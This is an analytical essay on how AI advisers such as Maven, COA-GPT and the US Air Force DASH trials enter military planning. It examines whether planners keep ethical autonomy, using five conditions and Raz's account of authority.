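# Human ethical autonomy when AI systems advise strategic and military planners

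## Where AI advisers enter military planning

Most military planning is staff work. Officers read reports, draft and test options, and bring a recommendation to a commander, who approves the plan or sends it back. An AI adviser is an artificial-intelligence system that does part of this work by giving a human planner information, options, forecasts or recommendations, while leaving the decision to her. Ethical autonomy is a person's capacity to reach a moral judgement through reasons she can examine, to act on it, and to answer for it. The moral worry is that a planner who approves what a machine has prepared could lose some of this capacity, even though the decision is formally still hers.

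According to an essay in E-International Relations (2022), the US Department of Defense has wanted AI in command work since at least the 1960s, and in the 1980s its research agency spent a decade trying to build battle-management systems to help commanders make sense of combat data. Today's software can also read an order and draft a plan in ordinary prose.

### From mission to orders

Commanders have staffs because no commander can absorb everything she would need to know. Each staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a running estimate, which is a continually updated judgement of its part of the situation, and planning combines these estimates. Armies number the planning steps differently but follow broadly the same order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), written from inside South Korea's defence establishment,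 matches AI techniques to each step. The paper presents a design, so it shows what an AI adviser could do but not how well it would do it.

Planning starts with mission analysis, in which the staff reads the order from higher command and works out what the unit must do and why. Some tasks are written in the order, but the commander has to infer others. For example, an order to secure an objective can imply that the unit must first hold the road to it. Since orders are text in a fixed format, a large language model (an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions) can extract the tasks and the higher commander's intent.

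Meanwhile, the intelligence staff builds a picture of the ground and the enemy. The proposed adviser starts with a template of how the enemy would arrange its forces according to its doctrine, fits the template to the real terrain, and corrects it with sightings. It then estimates where unseen units are. The finished map shows observed units in solid lines and inferred units in dashed lines.

The staff then develops courses of action, each a candidate plan for achieving the mission. Park and colleagues give the example of a battalion that must secure a hill and a road. The ridges across its path favour the defender, the road running forward favours the attacker, and the enemy has two companies and a platoon in front with most of another company behind. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate all the possible courses of action from data on routes, enemy positions and friendly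 forces. This claim is too strong, because software can list options only in the terms used to describe the problem. It will leave out waiting a week, or talking to the garrison, unless the description allows for them.

In a wargame, the staff plays each candidate plan against the enemy's most likely course of action to find where it fails. Rule-based simulations already do part of this. Park and colleagues want simulations that would estimate each plan's chance of success after training on doctrine, past battles and plans that officers have judged best. They add that the model that writes friendly plans could also write the enemy's, provided that it has learned enemy doctrine. This would save effort, but the wargame would be a less independent check than one in which an intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win.

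The staff then compares the surviving plans. The system that Park and colleagues propose would recommend the plan that does best on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. They insist that it also show how it reached each forecast and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. The commander decides which plan to approve. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, proposes that machines take over producing much of the analysis while the commander still decides how much risk and what losses to accept.

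In the last step, planners write orders that turn the chosen plan into instructions for subordinate units. Language models can readily do this kind of drafting. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has already used one of the Pentagon's AI platforms to produce a complete operations order for an exercise with nine writers, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

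### Levels of war, and the decision to go to war

Soldiers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. Tactics concerns how units fight, and Park and colleagues apply the term to corps and smaller units. Operational art arranges those fights into a campaign. Strategy concerns whole theatres and nations, and also involves diplomacy and politics. The models differ by level. A tactical simulation may track single companies or vehicles, whereas an operational one typically lays a hexagonal grid over the map and reduces each unit to a combat-power score. Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their system because it involves more than military factors. Other developers have been less cautious about including it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists early warning, simulation and the analysis of courses of action among the strategic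 uses.

The resort to force, a state's decision on whether to begin a war or intervention, is also distinct from the conduct of the war once it has begun. Different bodies of law govern the two. A government and its closest advisers usually decide on the resort to force, while a division's planner works on the conduct of war. Staffs plan river crossings and supply routes repeatedly, in exercises if not in war, so there is data to train a model on and check it against. Governments rarely decide whether to go to war, and no two cases are much alike, so a model of those decisions has less to draw on. Governments can still face time pressure, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, warns that at the strategic level the response to a machine's analysis can avoid a conflict or escalate it.

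### Advisers, targeting tools and autonomous weapons

Most public argument about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Targeting tools help people find, identify and rank things to strike, but leave the attack to people. Planning advisers are used earlier, to produce all or part of a plan, such as an estimate of where the enemy probably is, a shortlist of three options to study, or a forecast of how long the fuel will last. Targeting tools and planning advisers are both decision-support systems, the general military name for computer tools that inform a human decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues use this name but warn that "support" presupposes that the tool strengthens the human role, when they found many instances in which the tool seemed to weaken it.

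One product can support both targeting and planning. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as software to scan drone video, which analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of it, now gives commanders a shared picture of the war and helps them with targets. Evidence from targeting is therefore relevant to planning, though approving or rejecting a proposed target is a much narrower decision than choosing a campaign plan.

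### How the advisers work

The oldest kind of adviser searches and optimises. Officers state a goal, the resources and the limits (fuel, range, the number of aircraft), and the software generates combinations, discards any that break a limit and ranks the rest by a score. The ranking takes into account only what the score includes. The simplest related tool is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Where the rules are fixed, the same input always gives the same output, and an officer can check the working.

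Predictive models work from examples. In the ICRC's illustration, a model recognises a missile by measuring how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data, and it returns a probability. Its output is harder to explain because no person wrote the rule it applies, and its training data becomes outdated when an enemy changes its habits. Prediction also favours whatever has been quantified. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) retells a story, which he admits is apocryphal, about Pentagon officials who in 1967 entered their figures for ships, tanks, helicopters and ammunition into a computer, asked when they would win in Vietnam, and received the answer that they had won in 1965.

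Large language models generate text a fragment at a time from patterns in their training text. They can summarise a hundred reports or turn a commander's guidance into draft options, but their prose reads equally well whether or not the plan would work. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, examines one such experimental system, COA-GPT, which generates courses of action.

An agent uses such a model to control other software. It breaks a task into steps, queries databases, runs programs and uses the results to choose the next step. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a blog post for the contractor Scale AI, describes planning agents intended to run thousands of simulations overnight to test the assumptions behind a course of action. A single agent system may thus contain all the other kinds of adviser. If it does, an error in the predictive model feeds into the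 search, and the briefing may then present the result with confidence.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

The best-documented systems are American. One of them, the Maven Smart System, is in wartime use. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users, from forward-deployed operators up to the president, and was supporting Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) adds that the department is making Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and that European Command has built its own command-and-control platform on it. Stanley was asking for money, so his judgment of Maven's success deserves less weight than his account of where it is used. In 2025 NATO bought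 its own version, MSS NATO, from the software company Palantir for its operational command.

The military can replace the model inside a system without replacing the system itself. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model operating on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that the Pentagon had just ordered its removal within six months. An officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to learn this again for its replacement.

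GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial language models, is also fielded, for unclassified work. Stanley put the number of users at 1.2 million in May, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the September figure. These numbers measure access, and most of the use may well be paperwork. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the platform, arrived on 31 August for document-heavy work that includes planning, and Military Times reports that officials do not intend the platform's models for combat. The separation from combat is less clear than this suggests. Stanley told Congress that some of the platform's 60,000 agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict.

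Agent Network is at an earlier stage. The department launched it in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. In January, when the project was still only an item in a strategy document, FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) described its scope as running from campaign planning to execution. Its first uses, military decision-making and "predictive targeting", are narrower, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that testing will continue through fielding. The launch therefore does not mean that the network has been proven to work. In November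 the Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Other systems have reached trials. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes the service's 2025 DASH experiments, in which AI tools generated courses of action and ranked them according to the situation and the commander's intent. The status of Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning project, is less clear, because the claimed results from the Pacific and European commands come from the company's own advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

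Outside the United States, the public record on planning systems is patchy, and Park and colleagues complain that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's systems are. The article in War on the Rocks cites Chinese procurement documents that present AI decision support partly as compensation for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Using AI for that reason would mean relying on it most where officers are least able to correct it. The Israeli systems that Nadibaidze and colleagues review (Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy) are used for targeting. They provide evidence about how people treat machine recommendations, but little evidence about how Israel plans campaigns.

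### Advice that comes before the choice

The essay in E-International Relations argues that the moral question arises earlier than the moment when a human approves or rejects a plan. "Decisions are process outputs," it says, so a change early in the process changes the decision, whoever approves it. The essay's military example is the decision point, a moment that planners anticipate when they write the plan. They list in a table the events to watch for and the response to each, so much of the deciding has already happened when the fighting starts. If software proposed the events and also reports that one of them has occurred, it has influenced the commander twice before she gives an order.

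Suppose an AI adviser marks a suspected enemy reserve behind a town on the planning map. The wargame uses that map, so every plan that goes around the town fails against a reserve that may not exist, and the staff drops those plans. The commander receives three options, all of which go through the town, and weighs them conscientiously, including the harm to civilians. She can refuse any of them, but the choice that mattered most for the people in the town, whether to go through it or around it, was settled two steps earlier by the adviser's estimate, which nobody presented to her as a choice.

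Human staffs also narrow the options a commander sees, and a tired captain can get an enemy reserve's position wrong as easily as a model can. But the commander can ask the captain why a route was dropped, and any of the officers who handled the question before it reached her could have objected. The ICRC is concerned about systems that combine these separate steps into a single output, so that the commander can only approve or reject a finished plan. She is then left to judge whether she trusts the system, which gets harder the more steps it combines.

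## Why planners want AI advisers when technology changes fast

An AI adviser that can settle a question before the commander sees it might look like a risk that armed forces could simply decline. Many officers believe that they cannot afford to decline it. Weapons and tactics now change so quickly, they think, that a staff working at its old pace will write good plans for a war that has moved on. Few of them set the argument out in full, but its steps are these:

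1. Weapons and tactics now change faster than staffs can learn about them.
2. AI advisers can detect change, generate options and spread lessons faster than staffs can alone.
3. Learning more slowly than the enemy costs lives and can lose wars.
4. So planners should use AI advisers.

The premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because an adviser could be faster than any staff and still recommend plans that fail. The argument also needs evidence that the advice is good and that the benefits of using it outweigh the drawbacks.

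### How fast war changes

The best evidence for the first premise, that technology changes fast, comes from Ukraine. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech given in Canberra in early 2025, the retired Australian general Ryan cites Oleksandra Molloy's research on drones in the war. She puts the current innovation cycle at between one week and about three months. Ryan spent two years at staff college in Quantico, long enough for at least eight such cycles.

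In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, US Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) assume that both sides will field new technology quickly and learn to use it during the fighting, at a pace that traditional soldier training cannot match. They also assume that staffs will have less and less time to plan, while the Army's planning process remains a long sequence of steps.

Molloy's figure describes drones, but much of what a planner needs to know changes far more slowly. A division's need for fuel, the law of armed conflict and, usually, the reasons for the war stay much the same from one month to the next. Ryan warns against treating every new observation from the front as a profound shift in warfare. The premise of rapid change is true of some equipment and the tactics that go with it, but an adviser built for that kind of change is not necessarily right for the rest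 of the plan.

Some of the steps that slow planning down are useful. McDowell and colleagues argue that staffs repeat themselves, discuss ideas in groups and restate the plan in several forms because this builds the understanding and trust that keep units acting together under stress. They complain that efforts to introduce new technology often aim to replace these habits. A staff that receives its plan in ten seconds misses the discussion that would have taught its members what the commander wanted.

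### Ryan's proposal: AI for learning as well as planning

Ryan's main interest is adaptation, which he describes as a cycle. An armed force watches its surroundings, judges what will succeed there, changes itself accordingly, stores and shares what it has learned, and measures whether the change worked. He thinks AI could improve every step.

Ryan's proposal has five elements. Leaders would build a culture of adaptation and define which failures they will tolerate, which he says cannot include the unnecessary death of non-combatants. The force would keep a range of AI tools, from very simple ones for tired soldiers under time pressure to ones that help ministers and generals decide on the force's size and structure. It would find out where its useful data is and who can access it. It would set measures of effectiveness, since winning battles more often is only a crude measure. Finally, it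 would simplify its procedures and reduce the number of senior committees. Ryan also wants to use AI to disrupt the enemy's learning, for example by deceiving its sensors and corrupting the lessons it collects. He would exclude AI altogether from some decisions, such as authorizing lethal force and making crucial political choices.

The proposal is a good test of the second premise because Ryan openly describes what stops armies from learning. Russian officers usually lose their posts or face punishment when their superiors think they have failed, so they have a strong reason not to report failure. Software that collects and circulates lessons would then spread false ones faster. Western forces store their data in different formats and under different security classifications. AI might help a little with the formats, but it cannot make frightened officers report honestly, and armies can cut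 committees or let junior officers make more decisions without it.

Detecting change is even harder. Ryan reports that, according to critics, one of several causes of Israel's intelligence failure before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was that human analysts warned of an attack but others ignored them because algorithmic assessments had not reached the same finding. If the critics are right, an AI adviser can slow an organisation's learning, because people may disbelieve someone who notices something the system did not detect.

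The Royal Air Force has tried using AI to detect trends much further ahead. Its strategy team is experimenting with software from the company Adarga in its research on threats and trends over the next 20 to 30 years, according to Defence Leaders' *RAF Augments Strategic Foresight with AI Technology*. The software searches, translates and summarises open sources from around the world, and the RAF is also trying out a tool that looks for early indicators of future events. The description relies heavily on Adarga's own claims and includes no results. The software can probably get through more foreign-language reports than an officer can, but nobody can check for a long time whether it picks out the trends that will matter in 2050. Testing it on past events is also difficult, because a model trained on recent text has been trained on accounts of how those events turned out.

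History supports the third premise. Ryan's example of failure is the US Army, which had prepared for war in central Europe, used the same tactics to beat Iraq in 1991, and then was slow to recognise that circumstances had changed after it captured Baghdad in 2003. But the Army had misread its situation, so a machine that wrote plans in seconds would have given it more plans for the wrong war. Learning faster is different from planning faster, and nearly all the experimental evidence is about planning.

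### COA-GPT

McDowell and colleagues describe a software suite that would create, analyse and compare courses of action almost instantly and keep them up to date with data from battlefield sensors. They point to an existing system, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), as the near-term core of this idea. Goecks and Waytowich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine along with the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The model then wrote a plan that ordered each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever was on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. A human could ask for changes in ordinary language.

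The researchers tested COA-GPT in a *StarCraft II* scenario in which a task force must cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating across a bridge. The researchers ran each version 50 times. After human feedback, the best version scored on average 3.4% below a human expert and above the earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT produced its plans within seconds.

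The result is less impressive than it sounds. The enemy mostly sat in fixed positions. The human feedback was the same two corrections each time, the second of which gave fairly detailed instructions for dividing the force. Friendly casualties were higher than under the other methods, possibly, as Goecks and Waytowich suggest, because COA-GPT gave its orders once at the start while the human and the rival systems could adjust throughout. Language models have improved a great deal since, so a rerun would probably score higher, but under the same rules a lost friendly unit and a destroyed enemy unit would still cancel out. Bridge crossings aside, a plan that trades units one for one scores the same as a plan in which nobody dies, and harm to civilians does not affect the score.

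Goecks and Waytowich also write that COA-GPT adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining. This claim matters most for the argument from technological change, but they did not test it. They used one scenario and left other terrain and forces to future work.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run the most relevant trials with serving personnel. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams spend about two weeks with military operators, building planning tools and testing them on invented problems. After the first sprint, in spring 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

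DASH 2, held that summer, focused on the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Developers first watched crews do the job unaided. In the final demonstrations, crews with the new tools competed against crews without them. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated thirty times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy on par with theirs.

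Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense compared the number of plans per second and reported a 400-fold difference in speed. The software delivered its full set of plans 120 times sooner than the staff delivered theirs. The "thirty times" in the official account refers to the number of options, probably over the whole trial, because two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. These figures are consistent with one another, but only the time to deliver a full set measures how long a commander would have waited.

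The two accounts are harder to reconcile on quality. Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Both statements can be true if the human crews' plans failed about as often. The official account also includes an estimate that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a human must check each plan. At 300 solutions per problem, that would take one person five hours, even at one minute each.

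The figures that advocates now quote come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. American, Canadian and British operators used tools from six companies and one Air Force team to work on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, told Henley that the machines were up to 90% faster. The software was far faster on either figure, though Henley does not explain why the drop from 19 minutes to under one, a cut of about 95%, exceeds Ohlund's maximum of 90%.

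The comparison of quality is much weaker than the comparison of speed. It sets the best tool against the typical human result, and the Air Force's account omits the other tools' scores. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the company behind the winning tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could process. The humans received about 20 pages of documents and had to remember them under deliberate pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The humans also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready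 for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Weather had caused the error in Claude's example, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% score therefore does not show that anyone has fixed the earlier fault. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions", a good foundation to build on. Her remark fits the high score, because a plan can be viable and still need a fifth of the work, and it probably better describes what using the tools was like.

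A campaign plan is also harder to judge than a plan for an airstrike. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes planners at the operational level balancing several lines of effort at once. Reinforcing one may win locally but exhaust the force elsewhere, while delay preserves combat power but gives up the initiative. Many of the effects depend on governments, other organisations and populations that are hard to predict. Raters can judge within minutes whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach its target, but they have no comparable way to score a plan for a theatre. The Air Force has continued with the smaller problems. In May 2026 it held a larger version of the sprint, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as expanding on and validating the earlier work. In July it asked teams for tools that recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action,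 according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone rated the plans morally. War on the Rocks explains "viable and tactically valid" as meaning roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Ohlund says the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the packaging of forces and routes, but he does not say whose risk he means. A plan to destroy a bridge at rush hour could easily count as viable and tactically valid, even if waiting two hours would spare the traffic. The 97% and 48% figures are therefore evidence about competence, and they don't show whether the machine or the crews proposed plans that a conscientious planner would want to carry out.

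### The ethical case for using them

Competence matters morally because a plan that runs out of fuel halfway can kill the people carrying it out, and a staff with three options may not have thought of the one that spares a town. A wider search could find that option. A 2023 Australian war college paper in The Forge, a military education journal, argues that AI may find plans that people would not. It bases this on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that baffled human experts. The paper also suggests that a human planner could steer the search towards plans that meet moral conditions she has set. McDowell and colleagues want their suite to compare the moral, ethical and political implications of plans as well as firepower and supply, which comes close to the AI ethical assistants that others have proposed.

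It is reasonable to hope that more options will lead planners to a gentler plan, but they help only if such a plan is among them and somebody picks it. If the software ranks hundreds of plans by speed and probability of success, a plan that spares a town may be ranked 140th, even though three staff officers who care about the town might have put it in their first three.

AI also appeals to planners because it saves time. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, told Henley that AI could free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". A planner who saves 18 minutes could use them to ask who lives along the route. But McDowell and colleagues want faster planning so that forces can exploit brief openings against the enemy, and time used for moral reflection is not available for that. Someone has to decide how to divide the time, and under fire the pressure will nearly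 always be to move sooner. A similar problem arises if armies use AI to shrink their headquarters, because the staff it frees will not be there to consider moral questions.

Since 2023 the debate has also included a stronger claim, that *not* using military AI can be irresponsible. Suppose an AI adviser reliably catches plans that would leave a convoy without fuel, and a commander bans it from her headquarters because she dislikes machines. If a convoy is then stranded and soldiers die, she cannot excuse herself by saying that humans made every mistake, because she turned down a way of preventing the deaths. A commander is responsible for the foreseeable results of declining a tool, as she is for those of her other choices.

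This argument seems right, and if so, leaving AI out is not always the cautious option. But the commander is at fault only if the adviser works reliably on this task in conditions like hers. When the evidence is a computer game and a few two-week trials, the same reasoning counts against adopting an adviser based on results from somebody else's clean data. Even if she has a duty to use the adviser, she doesn't have to let it write the plan. She could have her staff write it and use the software to look for mistakes, which would also have saved the convoy.

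### Old data and new weapons

An AI adviser trained on past data is likely to be least reliable about the newest technology, because there is the least data about it. This is a problem for the argument that planners need AI advisers because technology changes fast.

The paper in The Forge notes a version of this in AlphaGo. When the developers trained it on complete human games, it overfitted, meaning that it matched its examples too closely to do well on new ones. The paper compares this to armies that train to win the last war. It suggests that synthetic data could fill the gap, as developers of self-driving cars have combined real and artificial examples. Synthetic data works very well in Go because the rules never change and the program can play against itself as many times as needed. But a military simulator contains only what its builders know, so it does not include a new jammer until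 somebody has measured what the jammer does.

A language model can take a new weapon into account without having been trained on it, if someone describes the weapon to it. The DASH 3 tools worked this way, using a briefing packet that included the odds of particular missiles and jammers defeating a given target. McDowell and colleagues imagine an officer telling the system that "the enemy has weaponized trees, so avoid trees when possible", and the system adjusting the plan.

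In the case of the trees, the officer's instruction would help, and the software could pass the change through a hundred pages of orders far faster than a staff could, but a person had to notice the trees first. The adviser speeds up the response to a discovery much more than the discovery itself, and discovery was what the US Army got wrong in 2003. For a weapon that appeared last week, the odds in the packet are somebody's guess, and the software will calculate with a guess as precisely as with a tested figure. An enemy who knows this can also introduce errors deliberately. According to War on the Rocks, decoy formations and false signals can mislead such a system without anyone touching its software. Hochfellner proposes training officers in planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, so that they keep the independent judgement needed to notice when the advice has gone wrong.

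Defenders can fairly answer that human staffs also learned from the past, and that the crews in DASH 3 did badly when the problem was new to them. An adviser should be compared with a staff facing the same surprise, which DASH 3 did not quite do. The problems were new to the crews, but the packet contained nearly everything needed to solve them, which suits software that can retain all of it. A test of the argument from technological change would leave something out of the packet, such as a jammer that works on an unexpected frequency, and check whether the staff or the software first detects that the packet is wrong.

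## What it means for a planner to keep ethical autonomy

An AI adviser could pass that test and every other test of competence, and the officers who use it could still stop making moral judgements. This could happen even if its plans work, it detects when its data are wrong, and commanders who follow it lose fewer soldiers. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this loss of moral judgement the most pressing ethical risk of military AI, and fears that commanders will use the systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement.

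### Five conditions

A planner keeps her ethical autonomy over a decision to the extent that five things are true:

1. She notices what is morally at stake.
2. Her own judgement settles how the considerations weigh against each other.
3. She has real alternatives, and time to think about them.
4. She understands the reasons for her decision well enough to defend it.
5. She can refuse.

Suppose a plan would cut the electricity to a district to shut down the enemy's air-defence radars, and a hospital depends on the same supply. A planner who never learns about the hospital has made no moral judgement about it, however carefully she thinks about the radars. An AI adviser could help her by checking every building on the grid.

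The planner also has to decide how much risk to the patients the raid justifies. If the AI adviser gives each plan a single score that already weighs risk to patients against risk to aircrew, and she picks the plan with the highest score, she has not weighed those risks herself. She can rely on software to estimate how many hours the hospital's generators will run, but she has to decide for herself how much risk to aircrew to accept in order to protect patients.

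Her alternatives might include cutting the power for twenty minutes instead of a day. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an article in the Stanford International Policy Review, argues that a system that controls which options people see, and how many, can steer them towards choices they would not have made on their own, often without their knowledge. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, expects that once software makes fast planning normal, staffs may resist slowing down to check its results.

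To defend the decision, the planner must be able to tell an inquiry, or the hospital's director, why she accepted the risk, and her reason can't just be that the system recommended it. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) want AI advisers to give a detailed justification with every recommendation. This would help, but a planner could read the justification aloud to the inquiry without understanding it, so the inquiry would have to ask her a question that the text does not answer.

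INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* holds that human command must keep the capacity to start, monitor, redirect or stop an action at every level. If rejecting an AI system's advice would ruin a planner's career, a reject button gives her this capacity in name only. Klaus worries that colleagues who expect quick results will pressure or even bully cautious staff.

No commander in a war fully meets all five conditions, so ethical autonomy is a matter of degree. It is reasonable to demand more of it when more lives depend on the decision. The conditions apply only to the moral part of a decision. A planner doesn't lose ethical autonomy by letting software add up fuel, but how to divide scarce fuel between an attack and an evacuation is also a moral question.

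### What ethical autonomy is not

Writers on military AI use several names for roughly this idea. *Who Holds the Reins?* uses "cognitive autonomy", which its author and Bradley Boyd defined in an earlier piece and which includes knowing when to keep a choice and when to change it. Klaus writes of "human autonomy" and extends it to the front-line soldiers who carry out the plan. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson uses "human moral agency" for what strategic decision-makers might lose. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* prefers "distributed agency", because the relevant work is spread across many places and networked systems. The phrase "ethical autonomy" appears in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, which reports the view that such advisers should help people reason for themselves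 instead of acting as moral arbiters. Agency often means control over one's actions, but *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that this is not enough. A person can control everything she does and still not own the decision if the reasoning behind it came from elsewhere.

Engineers call a system autonomous when it can perform tasks without human control or supervision. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, asks whether such systems put people's autonomy at risk. The two kinds of autonomy can vary separately. For example, a program that only prints a list of options has almost no autonomy in the engineer's sense, but a planner could still rely on it instead of doing any moral thinking herself.

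Ethical autonomy is also different from legal authority. A colonel with full authority to approve a plan may sign it without thinking it through, and a captain who cannot approve plans may still see exactly what is wrong with one and refuse to draft it.

Meaningful human control is harder to separate from ethical autonomy. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted humans to control each individual attack by an autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it broadly as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose account Wood discusses, require that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved, and that its actions trace back to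 a proper moral understanding in at least one relevant person. The second requirement comes close to ethical autonomy, but a designer or a superior might meet it while the planner who approves the attack lacks that understanding.

Wood also gives an example of a person who keeps control of a system but fails to pay moral attention. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him. On a day when he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says he had control of the thermostat throughout but forgot to think about his colleague. In terms of the five conditions, he had every power he needed but did not notice what was at stake.

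Ethical autonomy does not guarantee the right result either. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, observe that someone who intends a wrong and does right by chance is no better a person for it. Conversely, a planner can meet all five conditions and still choose badly. A patient in the hospital would much rather have an officer who obeys a humane machine than one who thinks for herself and leaves the power off for a day. But the patient also needs somebody who can tell when the machine's plan is inhumane, and an officer who has stopped judging cannot do that.

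### Officers already defer

Officers routinely defer to others. They carry out orders they would not have given, accept a lawyer's judgment on whether an attack is lawful, and sign plans with annexes they have no time to read. If a commander can do all this and keep her ethical autonomy, it is not obvious why she should lose it by deferring to software that is right more often than her staff.

One philosophical answer is that a military planner never had ethical autonomy to keep. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets out Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If Wolff is right, a soldier gives up some autonomy whenever she obeys because someone told her to, and AI advice adds nothing new. But no army could run on this view, and most people do not think that a driver who follows a military policeman's signals has betrayed her conscience.

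In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how one person could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. His answer, the service conception, offers a way to keep both authority and autonomy. It has two main conditions. The first is the normal justification thesis, which Himma states in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*: authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what right reason requires by following it. The second, the independence condition, is that the matter must be one on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz, as quoted by Himma, says a legitimate authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends", so its order is not weighed alongside them.

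Military traffic control shows why it is sensible to follow an order instead of deciding for oneself. Headquarters knows where all the convoys are, while each driver knows only where her own is. If every driver chose her own route, the convoys would block each other. A driver therefore serves her own aims better by following the order, and she can recognize this herself.

Raz wrote about authorities, and an AI adviser has no right to give orders. But his test seems to support deferring to it all the same:

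1. A planner may defer when this makes her more likely to act rightly, and when acting rightly matters more than deciding for herself.
2. On some questions, an AI adviser would make her more likely to act rightly.
3. On some of those questions, acting rightly matters more than deciding for herself.
4. So on those questions she may defer to it.

This argument is sound for the generators and the convoys, but it is disputed whether it extends to weighing the patients against the aircrew. A defender of the machine will say it does, because the patients care about surviving, not about who does the weighing. This is a serious point, and insisting that officers have a right to work out their own morality at other people's expense does not answer it.

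A planner who relies on an AI adviser needs grounds for thinking it reliable. She can check its fuel estimates by counting stranded convoys, but checking its moral advice takes someone's moral judgement, so she cannot hand over that judgement entirely and still know that she was right to do so. Testing the adviser on easy cases and then trusting it on hard ones, as people do with human advisers, would give her little evidence, because nearly any adviser, good or bad, will agree that shelling a hospital for target practice is wrong.

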